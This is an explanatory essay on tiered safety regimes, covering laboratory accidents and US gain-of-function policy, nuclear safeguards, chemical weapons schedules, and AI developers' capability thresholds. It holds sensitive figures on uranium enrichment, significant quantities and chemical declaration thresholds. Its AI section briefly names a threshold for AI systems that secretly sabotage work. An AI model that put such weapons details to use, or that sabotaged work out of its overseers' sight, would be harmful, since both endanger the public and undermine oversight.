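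After causing a deadly outbreak in 2003, the SARS virus escaped from laboratories several times. Manheim and Lewis record infections of one researcher at a BSL-4 facility in Taiwan, one student at a BSL-3 facility in Singapore, and two researchers at a BSL-2 laboratory in Beijing in 2004. The Beijing infections spread to between 6 and 11 people outside the laboratory, depending on the source, and the mother of one of the researchers died. The lowest of the three levels had the worst result, as one would expect, but three cases are too few to prove anything about the effect of biosafety levels. The infections in Taiwan and Singapore show that serious mistakes also happen in higher-level facilities.

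Two influenza incidents came closer to global disaster. An H1N1 strain that had last circulated around 1950 reappeared in 1977 and infected millions of people. Specialists are now nearly certain that people reintroduced it, but they disagree on whether it was through a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a deliberate act. Most people over 20 had some immunity from earlier strains, which limited the damage. In 2004–5, a company sent out kits for testing laboratories' skills that contained the 1957 pandemic strain instead of a harmless one. The kits went to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. Nobody caught the virus, but few people born after the late 1960s would have had any immunity.

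Some failures had nothing to do with the scientists. Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, very likely began with leaking pipes between two laboratories at Pirbright. The waste in the pipes still required the highest category of containment, but nobody had properly inspected or maintained the pipes. Officials slaughtered herds at four sites, and Britain could not export meat normally for several months.

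#### The anthrax letters

Containment does little against people who have permission to be inside. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and others, infecting 22 people, 5 of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an army laboratory, but he killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the evidence.

Manheim and Lewis accept that the sender was a government researcher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups and faced almost no interference, yet its anthrax attack failed. The only bioterrorism deaths that Manheim and Lewis record came from a pathogen cultivated by a trained insider. They argue that extensive defensive research could therefore create more danger than it removes, and that governments should consider training fewer people in it. A single attack is weak evidence for this,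 and defensive research also produces vaccines and treatments. Their argument still matters for tiered regimes, because every laboratory working at the top tier adds to the number of people who know how to do harm.

#### What goes unreported

Manheim and Lewis call their list "a generously underestimated lower bound" on the American rate of incidents and think it probably misses even more in other countries. Incidents can go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing grants and governments fear embarrassment. The count also depends on who asks for records. Of the 71 events, 28 fall between 2003 and 2006, and a campaign group called the Sunshine Project requested records from American universities for the same years. Research on possible weapons had also expanded after the anthrax letters, however, which may explain some of the increase.

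In Belgium, only three laboratory infections had become public, none of them with a pathogen in the second-highest risk class. In an anonymous survey, laboratory staff reported another 74 to 95 infections over about five years, of which 19 to 26 involved pathogens in that class, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. Investigators find no obvious accident behind most laboratory infections, so even an honest laboratory may not know that something has gone wrong.

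Canada made reporting compulsory and has more complete data. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures, or about fifty a year. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* reports that 48 of the 67 pathogens and toxins in that year's confirmed exposures belonged to risk group 2, 15 to group 3 and none to group 4. Three people had confirmed infections. The lack of group 4 exposures is encouraging, but few laboratories handle group 4 microbes, and nobody can tell whether the stricter levels are safer per hour of work without knowing how many hours people spend on each group.

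American reports on select agents list hundreds of possible releases a year and one or two infections, so about 1 per cent of possible releases lead to an infection. Most biosafety failures are small, and the present system seems reasonably good at keeping them small. The record is much less informative about the risk of a pandemic starting in a laboratory, since one such event could do more harm than all the others combined.

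### The dispute over enhanced influenza viruses

In 2011 it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. Experiments that give a microbe new abilities like this are called *gain-of-function* research.

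Anthony Fauci, who then led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, argued in 2012 that the benefits of such experiments outweighed the risks. He thought a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that research could help the world stay ahead of it. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, replies that nobody had done a risk–benefit analysis before the experiments and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. A coronavirus caused the next pandemic after the ferret work. This weakens the claim that the experiments would give advance warning, though they may still have taught researchers something about influenza.

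The best-known estimate of the danger came from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied two probabilities:

chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that the infection then spreads around the world

One estimate of the risk that a laboratory causes a pandemic multiplies the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that an infection starts a pandemic. American select agent reports showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at BSL-3, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Models of how influenza spreads put the chance that an infection starts a pandemic at 5 to 60 per cent. Together these give a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance of at least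 one pandemic would be about 1 to 10 per cent. If such a pandemic killed ten million people, a hypothetical figure, the expected toll would be 1,000 to 10,000 deaths per laboratory-year. The true average would also depend on the tail exponent of epidemics, which measures how fast their probability falls as their size grows.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that general figures for BSL-3 laboratories did not apply to his own. His staff used extra barriers and respirators, were vaccinated, and could be given antiviral drugs and isolated if something went wrong. After allowing for these precautions, he put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, which is at least three million times his estimate.

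Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory should be safer than the average one, but his figure is far below anything that experience could confirm. Twenty years without an infection shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that a laboratory's annual chance of one is below about 14 per cent. Getting from there to one in billions requires multiplying the estimated effects of many precautions and assuming that they don't fail together. Several accidents, including those with the mislabelled flu kits and the live anthrax in Oakland, began with people who did not know that they needed the precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is based on actual infections, but only four, in laboratories that mostly worked with other microbes.

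In 2016 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific delivered its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, an independent study commissioned by the American government. The study mostly compared altered strains with natural ones, because data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes were too poor for reliable absolute figures. This helped identify which kinds of alteration deserve the most concern, but it did not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics. Wain-Hobson complains that the study was mostly about risks and never weighed them against the supposed benefits.

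### American policy since 2014

The United States began regulating this research separately in 2012, with a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biological research that someone could readily misuse. In September 2014 the government required institutions to screen for such work, reasoning that they know their own research best (Federal Register, 2014). A month later it paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework requiring a panel to review proposals for work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department funded them.

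According to NIH, a 2024 policy merged these rules into one that covers two categories: dual use research of concern, and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it. NIH then ended its support for what the order calls "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended its funding for all other such research.

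The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It has three tiers:

- Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. This means work that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful or easier to spread, helping it to resist drugs or vaccines, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. The creation of "mirror organisms", microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, also counts.
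- Agencies may fund research that could potentially lead to one of these outcomes only after a single independent body has reviewed it. The scientist and a local committee of at least five experts must first assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the dangerous outcome.
- Other research at home needs only a written statement from the scientist that it falls into neither category. The reviewers may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year.

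A scientist who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. For violations, an institution can lose its current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Biosafety levels specify how a laboratory must contain an experiment, and even the strictest, BSL-4, allows the experiment to proceed. Under the new U.S. policy, prohibited experiments cannot be funded at any level of containment, and the plan that reviewers approve must show how the scientist will avoid the dangerous result. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such research. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and interprets it as banning experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

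The ban's scope is unclear. The policy replaces a list of regulated agents with a judgement about risk, and its definitions cover almost any microbe that can cause harm. Whether an experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function depends on whether it could have significant negative consequences, which, under a footnote, reviewers should weigh against the work's value for new medical products. Two careful committees could easily disagree about whether the ban covers the same experiment.

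Critics have focused on this vagueness. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to frighten researchers away from infectious disease in general. The 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain paused. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also stopped some antibody research. These cases suggest that officials have applied a rule meant for possible pandemics to much milder hazards, although individual tuberculosis projects may carry risks that the totals don't show.

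By early December 2026 the system was only partly in place. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November, while another gives them 180. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The executive order's suspension continues until the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potential gain-of-function projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, which it does not appear to have done by early December. The select agent regulations continue unchanged.

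Even when complete, the policy will control only part of the danger. It covers institutions that receive federal life-science funding, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. It also does not restrict purely computational design of new microbes unless an entity of concern takes part, though anyone who tried to build such a design would face other checks, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories in other countries can continue with other funding, and an infection that starts in one of them could spread to the United States.

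## How do nuclear and chemical controls scale with danger?

No world body can stop a dangerous experiment in a microbiology laboratory, but in 1946 the United States proposed one for nuclear energy. It would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material in quantity. The plan failed, and states settled for rules graded by danger, which each government applies at home while international inspectors check its records of nuclear material.

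### The authority proposed in 1946

Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to study the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, began with the obvious idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to look for violations.

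In the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a board of consultants unanimously concluded that inspections alone could not enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. Making nuclear fuel and making nuclear explosive are largely the same process, so a country could get most of the way to a bomb without breaking its promise. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. Their main objection was political. If nations ran the plants themselves, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

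The consultants proposed instead to give the dangerous activities to an international agency and leave the rest to nations and companies. This would make inspection much simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the agency's hands would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, protection would be "vastly more difficult". Bostrom's later thought experiment about easy nukes is similar. In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants wanted the agency to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and to keep surveying for new ones.

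The consultants also thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. Their argument about uranium still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for an International Atomic Development Authority with different powers over different activities:

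- It would take control of uranium and thorium supplies.
- It would manage all plants producing fissionable material in dangerous quantities, own what they produced, and spread them around the world.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
- Nations and their citizens could use research reactors and radioactive tracers, and to some extent produce power, under licence from the Authority.

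This was a tiered regime with an international monopoly as its top tier. Baruch expected the line between dangerous and harmless activities to move as science advanced. He also addressed punishment, which the consultants' scheme had left open. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate, and he wanted no state to be able to veto penalties in the UN Security Council.

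### Why the plan failed

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once an adequate control system was working. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while only the United States had bombs. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's call for a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks. Under his proposal, the Americans would have disarmed in exchange for a promise that nobody could yet check. The consultants had tried to make the American sacrifice look smaller by arguing, in a passage that Atomic Archive reprints, that the monopoly would disappear anyway and that international control would only speed this up.

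The veto was the other sticking point. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic" soon after his speech. On 30 December the UN commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) expected Gromyko to oppose it in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

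A more generous American offer might have failed too. Soviet records in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Their own bomb project was already under way, and it succeeded in August 1949.

### Inspectors instead of owners

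Each country then developed its nuclear industry under its own laws. In the United States, for example, private companies have been able to run reactors under federal licence since 1954. The IAEA opened in 1957 with a much smaller role than Baruch had wanted, and it does not own mines or run plants. Under its statute, it helps members obtain nuclear materials and equipment, spreads scientific information, trains experts and administers *safeguards*, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.

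The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, put states into two classes. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty created roughly the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had thought hopeless, in which international inspectors check nationally run plants.

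### Grading nuclear material

The IAEA recommends that states sort nuclear material into three categories of physical protection against theft, according to its type, its mass and, for uranium, its *enrichment*, meaning the share of uranium-235 atoms. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, power-station fuel usually 3 to 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent. The same categories appear in a 1980 convention that requires its members to protect material in international transport and, since an amendment took effect in 2016, within their own borders.

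| Fresh (not irradiated) material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | – | – | 10 kg or more |

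The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. Operators should keep Category I material in an inner area inside a second guarded perimeter, watch anyone who works there and prepare for an armed attack. Category III material needs little more than a room with controlled access. Spent fuel can go into a lower category if it is so radioactive that a thief would get a dangerous dose. But governments largely oversee their own nuclear security. Responsibility for it within a state "rests entirely with that State", according to the IAEA, which helps only when a state asks.

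The second system is meant to catch governments. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), and at 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below that level. Three invented holdings show how the two systems differ:

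| Holding | Category | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with 3 kg of separated plutonium | I | 0.4 |
| Research reactor with fresh fuel at 19.75 per cent, containing 4 kg of uranium-235 | III | 0.05 |
| Fuel factory with 2 tonnes of uranium at 4 per cent, containing 80 kg of uranium-235 | III | 1.1 |

The factory has more than enough uranium-235 for a bomb, but it needs only the lightest protection because a thief could not use the uranium without an enrichment plant, which a government might have. The plutonium needs the heaviest protection, even though there is less than one significant quantity of it, because a thief would need little besides more plutonium to make a bomb.

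A government with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, can move quickly from the lower tiers to weapons-grade. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, an enrichment plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Removing another 105 brings the uranium to 20 per cent, and removing about 27 more brings it to 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade. The work is not exactly proportional to the atoms removed, but roughly two-thirds of it is done by 5 per cent and nine-tenths by 20 per cent. This is why inspectors worry about stocks enriched well below weapons-grade.

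The significant quantity and the form of the material together determine how often inspectors need to check. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Critics have long argued that the significant quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could build one with less.

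The method also works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras, seals and frequent partial counts as well as the annual accounts. According to Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian newspaper, about 250,000 significant quantities were under safeguards, most of it in spent fuel. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities and other sites. Together, these figures imply about 18 significant quantities for each day of inspection.

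States with very little nuclear material can sign a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the safeguards. Under the original version, a state does not have to send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA may not inspect. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw credible conclusions about such states. Since 2005 it has been asking them to adopt a stricter text, but some still have not. The weakness of this arrangement is that a state that belongs in a higher tier has no reason to say so.

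### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every member state to destroy its chemical weapons and gives none a privileged status. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they do. The ban covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what governments must declare each year and which sites the OPCW routinely inspects.

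| Schedule | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons with almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Nearly all production; at most one tonne per state, and only for research, medicine or defence against chemical weapons | All declared facilities |
| 2: weapon ingredients with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, which goes into both ink and mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
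| 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Production above 30 tonnes a year | Production above 200 tonnes |

A hospital laboratory that makes 50 g of a nitrogen mustard in a year for cancer research is working with a Schedule 1 chemical, but it does not have to declare this work because it makes less than 100 g. An ink company that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must declare it but will not get routine inspections. A plastics company that makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare its production and may be inspected. Inspectors can also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since these plants might be able to switch to making weapons.

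The order of the schedules reflects usefulness as much as danger. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet it is in the lowest schedule because manufacturers depend on it. This is proportionality in the legal sense, and it leaves inspectors with the least control over some of the gases that are easiest to obtain.

If routine visits cannot settle a suspicion, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The other state may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

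### What the nuclear record shows

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) counts nine, more than half a century after 1975. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. This is a good result for a system that Lilienthal's group expected to collapse under suspicion.

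Most failures have occurred where inspectors were not looking. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was verifying the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an "additional protocol" that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but states can choose whether to accept it. Syria secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA closed its remaining questions about Syria's nuclear past only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, and Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, credited the new government's cooperation.

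The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got around the tiers in another way, by selling the means to enrich uranium. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s, and he later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Workshops in several countries made the parts, many of which looked like ordinary industrial goods. Safeguards inspectors counted uranium and plutonium, so a buyer could acquire enrichment technology before having any material to inspect. Export controls should have caught the sales but mostly did not. Western intelligence agencies exposed the network, and in 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be stopped.

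#### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Iran is the hardest current case. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi reported undeclared nuclear material and activities at three Iranian locations. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined the attacks, and the inspectors left by the end of the month. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

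Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, and Radio Farda (2025) reported that it would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors aim to account for such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not had access to the main sites since the attacks some 17 months earlier, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA was therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which does not mean that Iran has diverted anything. Iran says it does not want a bomb, and the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation.

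Enforcement has been slow. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) notes that the board was legally obliged to report the breach to the Security Council but put this off at one meeting after another. The board made the report in September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak, Russia and China then voted against putting the subject on the Council's agenda. They could not veto a procedural vote, but they could veto new penalties, which is the problem Baruch raised in 1946.

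The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed any participant to bring back earlier UN sanctions without a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that Iran then said it would suspend a new arrangement for restoring cooperation with inspectors. The procedure restored the sanctions as designed, but it also made it harder to find out where Iran's uranium was.

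The NPT is under strain. Its 2026 review conference failed to agree on a final document, as had those of 2015 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The treaty remains in force without a final document, but the attacks may make other governments less willing to admit inspectors, since admitting them did not protect Iran.

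### What the chemical record shows

On the official record, chemical controls look more successful than nuclear ones. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors watched them destroy all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No nuclear treaty has abolished a whole class of weapon among nearly all the world's states.

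Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could watch only the destruction of what governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held its government responsible for further attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end the joint UN–OPCW investigation that had assigned blame, and the OPCW's members then voted to let the organisation assign blame itself. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the chemical programme, though his government had declared fewer than 30.

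Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because the world produces tens of millions of tonnes a year for uses such as water treatment and plastics. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not listed either, and treaty members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only afterwards. Using either chemical as a weapon was already illegal, since the ban covers any chemical used that way, but the routine system of declarations and inspections was not designed to detect either one.

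### Scarce materials or good rules?

Nuclear controls apply to materials that are very hard to make, which probably explains most of their success against terrorists and criminals. In 1994 German police seized 363 g of plutonium at Munich airport, and Czech police found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in Prague. Physical protection had failed somewhere in both cases, but the plutonium was less than a twentieth of a significant quantity and the uranium about a tenth. If a few hundred grams had been enough for a bomb, the same lapses could have been catastrophic.

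Scarcity of fissile material explains much less about why governments refrain from building bombs. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, or 5,500 significant quantities, although most of it is in Britain and France. It also has enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it has not built a bomb. Germany and several other rich countries could also build one. Alliances with the United States, public opinion and the consequences of breaking the treaty must account for a large part of their restraint. Safeguards help by letting each country see that its neighbours are not cheating. The consultants of 1946 thought inspectors could never provide that assurance. A government determined to have a bomb and willing to accept the consequences can still get one, as North Korea did.

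The nuclear rules also depend on scarcity. Counting kilograms is a sensible way to measure danger only because a bomb needs kilograms of a material that few people have. The ingredients of chemical weapons are common, and the thresholds run to tonnes. Governments still gave up their chemical stockpiles, probably in part because these weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. It is harder to see why a state would surrender a weapon it considered decisive, and the schedules did not stop Assad from using gas once he thought it would help him win a civil war.

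### The powers at the top

The nuclear regime is weakest in the states that have nuclear weapons. Safeguards apply in full to states without them, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986.

Specific limits did not help much at first. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, but both sides then put several warheads on each missile. The large cuts came around the end of the Cold War, when both governments wanted smaller arsenals. Treaties helped them verify the reductions but probably did not cause them. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to figures cited by Geo News, and the United States and Russia held 90 per cent of these.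 New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026. Three months later, the NPT conference failed to adopt its draft, which by then no longer directly called on them to negotiate a successor.

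## Have capability thresholds constrained AI developers?

Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as directly as inspectors can weigh uranium or check a chemical factory's output against a list. The danger depends on what the model can do, and even its developers learn much of that only by testing it. AI companies have therefore built tiers around *capability thresholds*, stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Most of these tiers are voluntary. The companies write the rules and decide when a model has reached a threshold.

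A company first sets a threshold by naming an ability that could lead to great harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It tests new models with exam questions, simulated tasks and experts who try to get dangerous help from them. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous answers, stop customers from misusing the model. Others stop thieves from copying its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. The company should hold the model back until the safeguards work.

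*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve developers with such policies. None of the twelve is Chinese.

### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. It modelled its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

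The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could secretly sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do. It also lists more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

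Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing safeguards. For future models, it has dropped fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and wants developers to make a strong argument that the model is safe. This approach shares a drawback with the WHO's flexible laboratory rules, because people with a stake in a project judge its safety. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is good enough. The company must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can also ask for a review.

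OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) much easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce this and still protect its own model better than the rival does.

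Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built on "Critical Capability Levels". In April 2026 the company added a second kind, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". A critical analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

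### How the companies treat biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that can help people make biological or chemical weapons. Their triggers are similar, but none has published a score that would determine whether a model has crossed its threshold.

| Company | Trigger | Evidence | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Its own tests and analysis, and some by outsiders, published in a Risk Report every three to six months | ASL-3: filters, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for finding ways round them, protection of the weights |
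| OpenAI (High) | The model gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automated tests, then closer study by experts; an internal group advises the company's leaders | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm | Early-warning tests, then a review of wider evidence | A written case that the risk is acceptable before general release, and protection of the weights |

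OpenAI compares its models with a fixed year. If it instead compared each model with whatever people could already get, every new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the company might never reach its threshold however dangerous models became. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for new weapons, with the best AI models of 2023 as an example.

The duties are less definite, because whether a filter is strong enough depends on how much effort people put into getting around it. Anthropic expects to meet its own standard for known weapons but says it cannot guarantee that it will do so against attackers who keep adapting.

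### Thresholds in law

According to GovAI, company frameworks like these have been a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. These laws mostly assign duties based on the size of the model or company, and leave the detailed work on dangerous capabilities to the developer.

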